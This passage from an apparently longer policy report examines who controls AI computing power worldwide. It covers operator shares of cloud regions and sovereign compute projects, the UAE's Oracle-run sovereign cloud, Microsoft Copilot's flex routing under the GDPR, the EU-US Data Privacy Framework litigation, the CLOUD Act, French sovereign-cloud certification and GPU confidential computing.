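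The same data are much less balanced when counted by operator. American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. American companies ran 63 regions outside the United States, while Chinese companies ran 19 outside China. Of the 84 regions in neither country, European companies ran at most six, so American and Chinese companies ran at least 78, or 93%. The sample exaggerates this dominance because it includes only American, Chinese and European companies, which excludes any South Korean or Indian cloud company, however large its data centers. The researchers acknowledge that smaller local providers may contribute a meaningful share of compute in their home markets.

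If sovereignty requires both a data center on national soil and a domestic operator, only the United States, China and a few European countries qualify. Requiring a domestic chip maker as well would probably exclude the European countries, because most of the chips came from Nvidia. Even Chinese operators used Nvidia chips in all but three of their regions abroad.

The two Oxford counts do not show a reliable trend, so it seems safer to treat each as a snapshot. China's total fell from 27 to 22 even though the second study included more companies. Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a region with V100s in 2023, but ITPro reports that Brazil was the only South American country in the later count. Cloud companies may have withdrawn old chips, or the researchers may have changed which chips they counted.

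### Projects outside the United States, by operator

Richardson and colleagues organized their count around operators rather than cloud regions. In 2024 they searched for projects in 193 countries with an AI search tool, then used ordinary web searches and industry databases where the tool found nothing clear. They checked every entry by hand. The dataset has 775 projects, including data centers, supercomputers and clouds, in 123 countries, with about $360 billion of existing and planned investment. A company counts as the operator if it runs the data center or provides cloud services there, but not if it only supplies chips or money.

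The share of projects that US companies operate depends heavily on whether large projects count for more than small ones. Richardson and colleagues report both versions, for all projects and for those that their sources described as involving AI:

| Operator | All projects | Investment value | AI projects | AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company, including in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
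| Company from the host country (other than China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

Suppose a country has four university clusters that cost $50 million each and one Amazon data center that cost $800 million. Amazon, an American company, operates 20% of the projects but accounts for 80% of the investment. If more money usually buys more chips, the share of investment is the better guide to who controls the country's computing power. In the dataset, too, US companies have a larger share of investment than of projects, because they tend to run the expensive ones. Foreign companies from neither the United States nor China run 12% of projects, but these are so small, or so rarely have a published value, that their share of investment rounds to 0%.

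US companies also own, finance or supply hardware to many projects they do not operate. When these are included, US companies have some role in 27% of all projects and 68% of investment value, and in 93% of the value of AI projects. Every AI project with information on its GPUs used American designs. American influence therefore reaches more projects through chips than through operators, although a company that has sold a chip usually has less control over its use than the company running it.

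Richardson and colleagues put the share of value under foreign operators at about 53%. They seem to have added all Chinese-operated projects to the American ones, but most of the Chinese-operated value is in China, where those operators are not foreign. If the Chinese part includes only projects outside China, which have 1% of the value, the foreign share is about 49%.

In 26 countries, all the investment that the researchers could link to a US or Chinese operator was American, and in eight, including Ghana, Senegal, Zambia and Bangladesh, it was all Chinese. Only five countries had a mixture, among them Kenya and Saudi Arabia. In countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, the researchers found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable US or Chinese operator.

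They also estimate how much of the world's computing capacity the United States could reach through either territory or operators. They take a figure from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that 54% of capacity is in the United States, and add the American-operated share of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

Using the 56% share for AI projects gives about 80%. Epoch's figures give a similar result. If the United States has 75% of GPU performance and China has 15%, and American companies operate 56% of the remaining 10% and nothing in China, the total is about 81%. These percentages describe legal reach, not actual control.

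### How far to trust the project data

The largest gap in the data is that some projects have no identified operator. The US share of investment would be 48% if none of these projects had an American operator and 84% if all of them did. Among projects with a known operator, US companies have about 75% of the value, but the unidentified projects probably don't have the same mix of operators. Some were still plans without an operator, and journalists are probably more likely to name Microsoft than a small local company.

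Investment is also only a rough measure of how many chips a project has. Large buyers get discounts, construction labor costs more in some countries, and part of any budget pays for land and buildings. Many projects had no published value, so they add nothing to the weighted results. If American companies announce their spending more often than others do, weighting by investment exaggerates their share. The dataset covers China poorly because China discloses little about its supercomputers and other sensitive projects.

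The search may have favored projects that governments had sponsored or publicized, because the researchers' standard question was whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects". The researchers also included planned data centers. Setbacks such as delays or cancellations had been reported for 12% of all projects and 30% of those in Malaysia, so some of the $360 billion may never result in working chips.

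Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, and governments have announced many projects since then. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks government-backed AI projects with substantial public investment. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, which CNAS updated in August 2026, finds that governments announced more such infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. More than three-fifths of the 185 projects in its index disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% after the index first appeared in April, so newer projects may depend somewhat less on foreign partners. But a partner can be a chip supplier or an operator, and a project that discloses no foreign partner may still have one.

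### The United Arab Emirates

In October 2023 the six companies in the Oxford census had three cloud regions in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). None offered GPUs, which put a very rich country in the Compute Desert. Its position has since changed a great deal. CNAS finds that the UAE and Japan together account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment in sovereign AI, although that total includes announced plans as well as money already spent.

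The Abu Dhabi government sponsors the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, which has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. One of the project's purposes is to keep sensitive government data in the emirate. It looks sovereign on the territorial measure because its site and chips are in the UAE.

The project depends on an American operator, Oracle, which provides and runs the cloud on infrastructure from the Emirati company G42 and its subsidiary Core42. US authorities could therefore use their jurisdiction over Oracle, including through the CLOUD Act, a US law on data that American companies hold abroad. The chips are also American designs, so Abu Dhabi needs continued US permission to expand or replace them. In Richardson and colleagues' dataset, a project like this would add $3.54 billion to the American-operated total, even though an Arab government is paying for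 it.

A much larger campus near Abu Dhabi would follow the same pattern. G42 is to build it and run it with several American companies, and it could eventually use five gigawatts of power. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the full site would have the equivalent of 20 million H100s around 2030, about as many as companies had bought worldwide by the end of 2025. If it is ever finished, the UAE would rank near the top of any count by territory. American companies would then have a great deal of equipment that depended on Emirati land and electricity, which would give the UAE some bargaining power. So far, though, the United States has been able to set conditions. According to the NZ Herald, an Emirati company gained access to Nvidia's and Microsoft's AI technology by agreeing with the Biden administration to exclude Chinese technology.

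## Microsoft Copilot and what happens when European chips run short

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into office programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. Its answers come from language models running on chips in Microsoft's data centers. For European business customers, those chips were normally in Europe until spring 2026, when Microsoft introduced "flex routing". This setting lets Microsoft use chips in the United States, Canada or Australia when demand peaks. The location of the chips and the legal ground for sending personal data to them can therefore change from one request to the next, even though the customer and the operator stay the same.

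### The EU Data Boundary

The EU Data Boundary is Microsoft's promise to keep business customers' data in the EU and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), whose members are Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. According to Microsoft's *Understanding the EU Data Boundary* (2024), the promise covered the storage and processing of customer data in Microsoft 365 and most services of Azure, the company's cloud platform, from January 2023. Microsoft's change log shows that the company extended the promise to pseudonymized personal data in January 2024 and to data from support and other professional services in February 2025. Microsoft (2025) says one benefit for customers is having fewer data transfers to assess.

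Microsoft's boundary differs slightly from the GDPR's because it includes Switzerland, which is outside the European Economic Area. Sending data from Paris to a company in Zurich can therefore count as a transfer under the GDPR, even though Microsoft has kept the data inside its boundary as promised. Such a transfer is easy to justify because an adequacy decision covers Switzerland.

The promise has always had exceptions. Since July 2024, for example, developers who rent AI models through Azure have been able to choose a "global" deployment, which may process their data outside the boundary. They had to select that option, whereas with flex routing some customers had to change a setting to keep their data in Europe.

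### Dates, defaults and destinations

According to Microsoft's documentation, flex routing is on by default for eligible tenants (customer organizations' accounts) created after March 25, 2026. Administrators of older tenants have to look up their default in Microsoft's Message Center, where the company posts notices to customers. Microsoft posted at least two versions of the notice. itelio's *Enabling Flex Routing in the EU and EFTA* (2026) reproduces one, in which the setting was on and would take effect on April 17. In another, which a reader with a Dutch tenant quoted under Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Compliance Nightmare* (2026), the setting would stay off unless the customer enabled it.

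News reports disagree about whether flex routing is on by default. TechRadar's *This new Microsoft 365 Copilot feature could throw your GDPR compliance into* (2026) reported that Microsoft had enabled it for all existing customers on April 17. ITdaily's *Microsoft keeps Copilot data within the EU by default* reported that Microsoft had abandoned the default and would ask every customer for permission, citing the company's statement to the Dutch news site Tweakers. schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing* (2026) interprets the same statement more narrowly, saying that large companies, educational institutions and public bodies might have the setting off, while other customers would still have it on. This version seems the most likely, because it explains why there were two notices and agrees with Microsoft's documentation, which in June 2026 still listed "on" as the default for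 new tenants.

The data that leave Europe can include much more than what the user types. Office 365 for IT Pros explains that Copilot adds emails, files and other material from the organization's account to a request before it reaches the model. A manager who types "summarize my correspondence with this employee" may therefore send months of messages to another continent. Microsoft encrypts data in transit and in storage, but TechRadar points out that the data must be readable while the model processes them.

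Stored data stay inside the boundary, except for what Microsoft calls "limited pseudonymized data", which it may keep elsewhere for security and operational purposes. schneider.im notes that Microsoft does not define this category precisely and that pseudonymized data are still personal data under the GDPR. A customer therefore cannot assume that flex routing leaves data abroad only while foreign chips are processing them.

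To refuse, an administrator opens the Copilot settings in the Microsoft 365 admin center and chooses not to allow "Flexible inferencing during peak load periods". Inference then stays inside the boundary even at peak times. Microsoft promised to apply such changes within a week, so a customer who opted out on April 16 could still have had some requests processed outside the boundary. A separate setting covers Copilot in Microsoft's business software, including Dynamics 365 and Power Platform. It can be stricter than the main setting but not looser. Microsoft does not offer flex routing to customers who have bought its "multi-geo" service, which lets an organization store data in several chosen regions.

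The three destinations make sense if Microsoft wants chips that are idle while Europeans are at work. Suppose its European chips can answer 100,000 Copilot requests a minute, and at 10 a.m. on a summer Tuesday in Berlin customers send 110,000. It is then 4 a.m. in New York and 6 p.m. in Sydney. Microsoft could make some users wait, answer with a smaller model or send 10,000 requests elsewhere. It could also buy enough chips for Europe's busiest hours, but new chips are expensive and slow to arrive, and many would be unused at night. Microsoft says the peaks are usually short but gives no figures for how often they occur or how many requests leave Europe. Office 365 for IT Pros doubts that Copilot has enough users to exhaust European capacity, though the same chips may also serve other Microsoft products.

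### When the GDPR allows a transfer

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of Europe, but it does not require anyone to process the data there. ITdaily is mistaken when it reports that Microsoft must keep European customers' data on European soil to comply. An organization can check in four steps whether a transfer is lawful.

1. **Decide whether there is a transfer.** If Microsoft's Irish subsidiary passes a prompt to its American parent for inference, a separate company outside the European Economic Area receives the data, so there is.
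2. **Look for an adequacy decision.** If the destination has one and it covers this particular recipient, the transfer needs no further safeguard.
3. **Otherwise, use an appropriate safeguard.** This usually means standard contractual clauses, a set of terms written by the Commission in which the recipient promises to protect the data. A corporate group can instead adopt binding rules for all its companies, if regulators approve them.
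4. **Assess the destination's law.** A contract does not bind a foreign government. An organization that relies on the clauses must therefore examine whether local law, especially on surveillance, would prevent the recipient from keeping its promises. If so, the organization must add protection that solves the problem or not send the data.

Encryption is a common added protection for stored data because the sender can keep the key. It helps much less with inference because the model normally has to work on readable text. The GDPR also has exceptions for particular situations, such as sending a guest's name to a foreign hotel to make a booking, but they poorly suit routine use of an office assistant.

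Even with a legal ground for the transfer, the customer must still have a lawful reason to use the data at all and must tell the people concerned about transfers. A processor may transfer data only on the controller's documented instructions. Microsoft could argue that a customer who accepts its terms and leaves the setting on has given such an instruction, but that argument is weaker if the customer never noticed the change.

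### One prompt sent to three countries

Suppose a small Dutch company has flex routing on, and a manager asks Copilot to summarize emails about a dispute with an employee. Which laws apply depends on where Microsoft sends the request.

In the United States, the adequacy decision covers only companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework and promised to follow its privacy rules. Microsoft has joined, so a transfer to the American parent can rely on the decision, and the Dutch company does not need standard contractual clauses for it.

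Canada has an older adequacy decision, which covers recipients subject to the country's federal privacy law for businesses. That would probably include a Canadian Microsoft company that ran the model as a commercial service. The decision does not cover every organization in Canada, so the customer would have to check who receives the data.

Australia has no adequacy decision, so the transfer would need another safeguard, most likely the standard contractual clauses, along with an assessment of Australian law and the powers of Australian agencies.

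The legal ground for a transfer depends on which company receives the data as well as where the chips are. Microsoft's flex routing documentation lists the three countries but not the companies that handle requests there. If the American parent received the prompt and passed it to an Australian affiliate, the second step would be an onward transfer and would need its own protection.

Customers also cannot choose among the destinations, because the setting only allows or forbids flex routing as a whole. A company that wanted to rely only on adequacy decisions could not accept the United States and Canada while excluding Australia. It would have to forbid flex routing or prepare for a transfer to Australia.

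Some organizations have stricter duties than the GDPR imposes. The invented German hospital could not send patients' notes to Australia even with standard contractual clauses, because Section 393 requires an adequacy decision. Contracts can also impose stricter duties, such as when a law firm has promised a client that all processing will take place in the EU. These organizations should turn flex routing off, although American authorities would still have power over Microsoft as an operator.

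### The EU-US Data Privacy Framework

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision EU 2023/1795* (2023), the adequacy decision on which the Data Privacy Framework rests, remains in force, although some websites have wrongly reported that the framework was struck down. More than 3,700 organizations were taking part in November 2026, according to Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026). But the framework's future is uncertain, partly because the Court of Justice annulled both of its predecessors, Safe Harbour in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020.

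After the second defeat, President Biden issued an executive order that limited surveillance by US intelligence agencies. The US government also created the Data Protection Review Court, a body within the executive branch that reviews Europeans' complaints about such surveillance. The Commission based its 2023 decision on these changes. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. According to *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* (Pingen and Wahl, 2025), he argued mainly that the review court was not independent of the executive, and that American agencies could collect Europeans' data in bulk without prior approval from a court or another independent body.

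The General Court rejected both arguments on September 3, 2025. It found enough guarantees of the review court's independence, including a rule that the government may dismiss its judges only for valid reasons. An executive act had created the review court, but EU law requires essentially equivalent protection, not identical institutions. The General Court also held that reviewing bulk collection afterwards could be sufficient. Critics replied that a president could revoke the executive order at any time.

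The General Court's judgment covers only whether American protection was adequate when the Commission adopted its decision in 2023, according to IDPC's *European Court dismisses an action for annulment of the new framework* (2025), a notice from Malta's data-protection regulator. Latombe has appealed to the Court of Justice. That court has allowed Microsoft to support the Commission in the case, according to Newman's *Microsoft allowed to intervene in EU-US data transfer framework appeal* (2026).

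On June 29, 2026, the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without giving a reason. The FTC enforces the promises that companies make under the framework. The ruling contradicts the 2023 adequacy decision, which describes the FTC as independent and says the president can remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) counts 259 references to the FTC in the adequacy decision and argues that the framework's whole structure has "just collapsed". noyb is the campaign group of Max Schrems, who won both earlier cases, and its claim is a legal argument, not a court's finding.

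The European Data Protection Board was more cautious. In a July 31 letter, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, its chair, Talus (2026), asked the Commission to assess whether the ruling affects the framework. Talus noted that the GDPR makes effective, independent supervision one of the main elements of an adequacy assessment.

Officials on both sides defended the framework in November. Alex Greenstein of the US Department of Commerce told a conference that the FTC still had the power and the duty to enforce companies' promises, Duball reports. Greenstein added that a complaint goes through the company, an independent dispute process and binding arbitration before it reaches the FTC. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data, and that the Commission was still assessing it.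 IAPP's *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress* (2026), an opinion piece, also disputes the claim that the ruling undoes the Data Protection Review Court.

Greenstein's answer shows that enforcement can continue, but it does not fully meet the objection, because a president could now dismiss commissioners for pursuing a favored company, even if none ever does. But independent supervision is only one element of the assessment, and the General Court has already accepted institutions quite unlike Europe's. The law firm Skadden sees at least a reasonable possibility that the Court of Justice will annul the decision and advises companies to plan for it (*Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions For EU-US Data Transfers*, client alert, Mondaq, 2026).

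According to the alert, a judgment in Latombe's appeal is likely in the first half of 2027. Because that case concerns the situation in 2023, the Court may be able to decide it without ruling on *Slaughter*. Schrems was preparing a separate challenge based on *Slaughter* but had not filed it by mid-November, and Skadden estimates that a case started in 2026 would take until 2029 or 2030 to reach the Court of Justice. The Commission could also repeal its decision, though Skadden considers this unlikely.

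If the Court annulled the decision, a Copilot request sent to the United States would need the same kind of safeguard as one sent to Australia. Many companies already have standard contractual clauses for this reason. How well these work would depend on the Court's reasons. An objection to the FTC alone would probably leave the clauses usable because, as Klingvall noted, they depend on other institutions for oversight. An objection to American surveillance would be more serious because companies would have to consider the same surveillance laws in their transfer assessments. Section 393 would prevent the German hospital from using the clauses as a fallback.

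### What customers give up to choose where the chips are

OpenAI makes a more explicit promise about where its chips are. Its "data residency" fixes where it stores a customer's content, while "inference residency" also fixes the location of the GPUs that process this content. *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists ten regions for storage but only three for inference residency: Europe (the European Economic Area and Switzerland), the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Inference residency is open to eligible ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers.

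The guarantee applies only to work on GPUs. Ordinary processors elsewhere may still check a user's identity, route the request or do other tasks, and outside services connected to ChatGPT follow their own rules. A European customer therefore cannot rule out a transfer based on inference residency alone, and would also have to check whether these other steps involve personal data and which company performs them.

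Amazon's cross-region inference lets customers of Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, spread their requests over several cloud regions to get more capacity than one region could provide. They can limit this to a geographic area such as the EU or allow it worldwide. With the EU option, a request from Frankfurt might run in Paris or Stockholm. This need not involve a transfer under the GDPR, but it would break a promise to process data only in Germany. Amazon has offered some models about 10% more cheaply with worldwide routing, so keeping inference in Europe can cost more.

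| Service and setting | Where the model may run | What the customer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, flex routing off | EU and EFTA | Spare capacity on other continents at peak times |
| Copilot, flex routing on | EU and EFTA, or the United States, Canada or Australia at peak times | Certainty about the country and a single legal ground |
| ChatGPT, European inference residency | European Economic Area and Switzerland | Some features, including the coding tool Codex, third-party GPTs and anything still in testing |
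| ChatGPT, Emirati inference residency | United Arab Emirates | All models except GPT-5.2, as well as image generation |
| Amazon Bedrock, EU cross-region inference | Several EU regions | Control over which EU country processes a request |
| Amazon Bedrock, global cross-region inference | Supported regions worldwide | Control over the continent, in return for more capacity and sometimes a lower price |

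OpenAI doesn't charge Enterprise and Edu customers extra for data residency, so the main drawback for them is losing features. The Emirati restrictions show how much a small region can limit the choice of models. An operator has to install enough chips in the region to run each model it offers there, even if few local customers use that model.

Promises to process data within a single country make chip shortages harder to manage. In 2025 Microsoft announced that it would offer in-country processing for Copilot in 15 countries. *Microsoft expands data sovereignty controls for Microsoft 365 Copilot to 15 countries* (Hyde, 2025) lists Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden among those due in 2026. If a customer's requests must stay in Germany, Microsoft cannot process them on idle chips in Sweden, even though both countries are inside the EU Data Boundary. Microsoft therefore needs more spare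 chips in each country to maintain the same service, or customers will get slower answers at busy times.

Some Copilot features are unavailable to customers who refuse to let their data leave their region. Microsoft also offers models from Anthropic, but its EU Data Boundary does not cover them, so it turns them off by default for customers in the EU, EFTA and the United Kingdom. PUPUWEB's *MC1242588 AI in SharePoint (Knowledge Agent)* reproduces a notice that EU and British customers who keep these models off will get an error message instead of the AI features in SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents. In regions without the Azure service that runs OpenAI's models, Microsoft requires customers to consent to processing elsewhere before their customer-service staff can use Copilot.

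## The US CLOUD Act and data centers in Europe run by American companies

A customer that turns off flex routing keeps its Copilot requests in Europe, but an American company still runs the chips. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can require that company to hand over data it holds in Europe, just as they can for data it holds in the United States. American companies run most of the cloud regions with AI chips outside the United States and China, so the law affects many customers who chose a European region for legal reasons.

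### What the Act requires

The Act grew out of a dispute with Microsoft over a US warrant for emails that the company stored in Ireland. A federal appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. The Supreme Court was due to settle the issue when Congress passed the Act, which made the case moot, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains.

The Act's central provision, Section 2713 of Title 18 of the US Code, applies to companies that provide communication or remote computing services. If they receive a valid order, they must preserve or disclose customers' content and records within their "possession, custody, or control", whether inside or outside the United States. To obtain content, investigators need a warrant from a judge, based on probable cause that the content contains evidence of a crime. The US Department of Justice's *Promoting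 Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* argues that the Act only clarified existing law and left these standards unchanged.

*Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control'* (Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire, 2019) points out that the Act does not define that phrase. In other kinds of cases, some US courts have looked for a legal right to obtain the records, while others have accepted the practical ability to get them. If a US cloud company's wholly owned German subsidiary holds a hospital's files in Frankfurt, and engineers at the American head office can open them, the parent has the practical ability to produce them. If the subsidiary has blocked the engineers' access, prosecutors could still argue that the parent can order it to hand over the files. They would have a much weaker argument against an American company that owns no shares in the data center's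 operator and has no access to its systems.

European companies can also come under the Act. According to Microsoft's *The CLOUD Act*, a foreign provider may be subject to it just by offering online services in the United States. But those services give US courts jurisdiction only over cases that arise from them, according to Inside Privacy. A US subsidiary is more exposed, because authorities can order it to produce any data it controls, including data its European parent holds. A French cloud company's sales office in New York, however, would have little to hand over if it had no access to the servers in France.

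A provider also cannot disclose data it no longer has, so a warrant for the German hospital's notes would yield nothing if served the day after the operator summarized them. The emails and documents that Copilot draws on are easier to obtain because Microsoft stores them for the customer.

### Objecting to an order, and Article 48 of the GDPR

The Act gives a provider 14 days to ask the court to cancel or change an order that conflicts with foreign law (Morgan Lewis' *Government Requests for Data CLOUD Act Attempts to Provide Guidance*, 2018). The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is not a "United States person" and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government" (WilmerHale's *Congress Enacts Law Clarifying Reach of Warrants for Overseas Data*). The court then weighs the interests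 of both countries (a comity analysis). It can set the order aside only if disclosure would break the foreign law and the interests of justice favor doing so.

This procedure is not available for a conflict with French or German law. According to the text in EPIC's *CLOUD Act*, a foreign government qualifies only if it has an agreement with the United States in force under the Act. Only the United Kingdom and Australia have one. The United States and the European Commission began negotiating in 2019 but have not finished. The Act does recognize challenges based on foreign law, as Microsoft says, but a provider defending an EU customer has to rely on the older comity doctrine developed by judges, which the *CLOUD Act* leaves in place without setting out how it applies.

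Article 48 of the GDPR allows a foreign order for personal data to be recognized or enforced only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Under such a treaty, US prosecutors would ask the French authorities to obtain the data under French law, whereas a CLOUD Act warrant bypasses those authorities.

Article 48 leaves other grounds for transfer available, so it is not a complete ban. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) deal with requests that foreign authorities send directly to organizations in the EU. Cooley's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 of the GDPR* describes a two-step test in which the organization needs both a legal basis for disclosing the data and a ground for the transfer. A US warrant alone provides neither. The Data Privacy Framework does not cover prosecutors, so it would not help either. The remaining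 exceptions, such as important reasons of public interest recognized in EU law, are narrow.

A company could therefore face a European fine of up to 4% of its worldwide revenue for obeying the order, or penalties for contempt of court in the United States for refusing. The American parent has a strong reason to comply if its objections fail, because its head office is within reach of the US court.

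### What Microsoft told the French parliament

On June 10, 2025, a French Senate committee investigating public procurement asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee that Microsoft would never transfer French citizens' data to foreign authorities without the French authorities' consent. He replied, "No, I cannot guarantee that" (the French Senate's *Urgent Action Required to Avoid Going Off the Rails*, a summary of the committee's July 2025 report). The question concerned data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, a central purchasing body for schools and town halls (heise online's *Not sovereign*). According to the testimony, no European company had been affected (PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*).

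Microsoft's own figures show that such disclosures happen, but rarely. The figures cover "enterprise" customers, generally companies, governments and schools with more than 50 paid users.

| Period | Requests for enterprise data from all countries | Non-US customers whose content, stored abroad, went to US law enforcement | Of these, in the EU or EFTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 166 | 1 | 0 |
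| July–December 2024 | 173 | 5 | 0 |
| January–June 2025 | 168 | 5 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 190 | 3 | 1 |

The European customer in the first half of 2025 was a contractor for the US government. Microsoft calculates that such disclosures make up 0.008% of all demands it has received since the Act passed, but most of those demands concern personal accounts, such as Hotmail and Xbox. The eight foreign customers in 2025 are equal to about 2% of the 358 enterprise requests, though eight is still very few for a company of Microsoft's size.

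Individuals are more exposed. According to Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*, the company received 5,587 demands for consumer data from US law enforcement in the second half of 2025, and 115 of these were warrants for content stored outside the United States.

A French National Assembly committee chaired by Philippe Latombe, the member of parliament who is challenging the Data Privacy Framework, returned to the subject on May 13, 2026. The Assembly's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records that he and the rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, repeatedly asked whether the companies would have to hand over data once they had lost every appeal. Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, did not answer yes or no. She testified that Microsoft had never disclosed data from a European public administration and that there had been one case involving a private company in three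 years. Microsoft's reports list two European customers in 2025 alone, so she may have been counting only French companies. Google's representative answered more directly, saying that Google cooperates when a judge in any country where it operates asks it to. Amazon's representative testified that the company had never given the US government data belonging to businesses or governments outside the United States.

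The law enforcement figures exclude intelligence requests. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the US government make providers hand over the communications of specific foreigners abroad. A special court approves the program each year but does not issue a warrant for each target. US law allows Microsoft to report the number of FISA orders and affected accounts only in ranges. In the first half of 2025, it received between 0 and 499 orders for content, which affected between 33,500 and 33,999 accounts worldwide. Microsoft does not say how many belonged to Europeans, and one person can have several accounts.

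### How much American ownership matters

Some argue that storing data in Europe does not protect it from US law if an American company runs the data center, because US courts can still order the company to disclose it. Neither Microsoft's promise to keep data in Paris nor a stricter contract would bind a US judge. In this view, the small number of disclosures shows only how the United States has used its power so far. A French bill originally required public cloud contracts to exclude foreign laws that apply abroad. According to a document from the French National Assembly, the Senate's law committee rewrote it because of the legal difficulties and tied it to existing French rules for sensitive data. The French senators fear that a foreign government could use such data to put pressure on France.

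Defenders of the American companies reply that the Act allows neither bulk access nor economic espionage, and that European governments have similar powers. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires its members to be able to compel providers on their territory to disclose data they control, wherever it is, as the Justice Department's announcement of its white paper notes. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 2026, lets authorities in one member state order a provider to produce data wherever it is stored. Authorities use these powers often. Google told the National Assembly that it receives nearly 15,000 requests a year in France and answers about 80% of them.

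Both sides have a valid point, and which one matters more depends on the customer. A manufacturer deciding whether to run an office assistant on Microsoft's chips can reasonably give more weight to the low number of disclosures. A French ministry that handles diplomatic or defense data has to consider what a US government might do in a serious dispute, and past figures are a poor guide to that. The ministry also has little reason to be reassured that European governments have similar powers, because it is already subject to French orders, and American ownership adds orders from a government that French voters can't influence.

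The legal danger that receives the most attention may not be the largest, since keeping data in Europe does not prevent an American company from closing an account. According to the consultancy APCO, a National Assembly report of July 2026 was the first French parliamentary text to address whether a foreign government could switch a service off. One of its cases concerns Nicolas Guillou, a judge at the International Criminal Court whom the United States sanctioned.

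### French certification and "sovereign" clouds

France has gone furthest in setting ownership requirements for cloud services. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards a certification called SecNumCloud to services that meet these and strict security requirements. The operator must have its head office in the EU, and companies from outside the EU may hold no more than 24% of its capital or votes individually and 39% together. Since 2021, ministries that put sensitive data in a commercial cloud have had to choose a certified service, and a law of May 2024 confirmed this requirement. Google's representative told the National Assembly that Google could not qualify because it is American.

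American companies can still supply the technology. Thales, a French defense company, controls S3NS, a cloud provider that uses Google's software. Google has an observer's seat at S3NS but no vote or veto. S3NS received SecNumCloud certification in December 2025 after five years of work, but the certificate does not cover ready-made applications such as office programs. Orange and Capgemini created a similar company, Bleu, with Microsoft's technology. According to de Bilbao, Microsoft has no shares in Bleu and no operational control over it. A CLOUD Act order against Microsoft should therefore not reach Bleu's data under either interpretation of "control".

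Bleu and S3NS still need American software. The Senate committee rejected Bleu as a lasting solution because its American supplier could cut off access to the technology. A service can run for some time without updates, but it becomes less secure and falls behind, which matters a great deal in AI.

Certification also does not ensure that public bodies buy certified services. France's Health Data Hub, which collects health data for research, including work on AI, chose Microsoft's Azure in 2019 as a temporary two-year solution and was still using it six years later. The Senate committee found documents suggesting that a French host could have met the security requirements, but at a higher cost and with a delay of five to eight months. The education ministry also awarded a contract for Microsoft products, worth an estimated €75 million over four years.

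Amazon owns and offers another kind of sovereign cloud. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud, launched in January 2026, is physically separate from Amazon's other data centers and has only European staff. Amazon says it could keep running if Europe lost its connection to the rest of the world. This setup makes it harder for staff at Amazon's Seattle headquarters to retrieve a file, and Amazon could argue in court that the American parent has no practical ability to do so. But the parent still owns the subsidiary that runs the cloud, and a court could conclude that its legal rights give it control of the data. Some American companies also sell fully disconnected systems. If the customer operates one in its own building, the supplier doesn't hold the data.

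Customers can instead use a European operator with no American owners or operations. Such an operator is largely beyond the CLOUD Act's reach, but it may offer fewer services and AI chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 70% of Europe's cloud market, according to Techzine's *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious, but spare the US*, and European companies' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022.

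### Confidential computing on GPUs

Customers can also encrypt their data and keep the keys. If Microsoft holds only encrypted files, it cannot hand over readable data, and it says the CLOUD Act does not override such encryption. But inference requires readable text, so confidential computing is designed to decrypt the data only inside hardware that the operator cannot look into.

Nvidia introduced it for GPUs with the H100 generation. Most of the system is proprietary, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, had to reconstruct its workings from scattered documents and from experiments on the one component whose code is public. A typical request goes through these steps:

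1. **Protected memory.** The server's main processor, from Intel or AMD, starts a virtual machine (a separate computer simulated in software) and encrypts its memory. The operator's own management software cannot read it. The GPU switches to a confidential mode in which its hardware blocks outside access to most of its memory.
2. **Encrypted links.** The virtual machine and the GPU agree on secret keys. Data travels between them through ordinary memory and wiring, which the operator could observe, so the sender encrypts everything first. When a model needs several GPUs, the links between them need protection too.
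3. **Attestation.** Each GPU contains a secret key from its manufacture. It uses this key to sign a report on its firmware and settings, and the main processor does the same for the virtual machine. The customer's software checks that the signatures are genuine and that the reports match approved versions.
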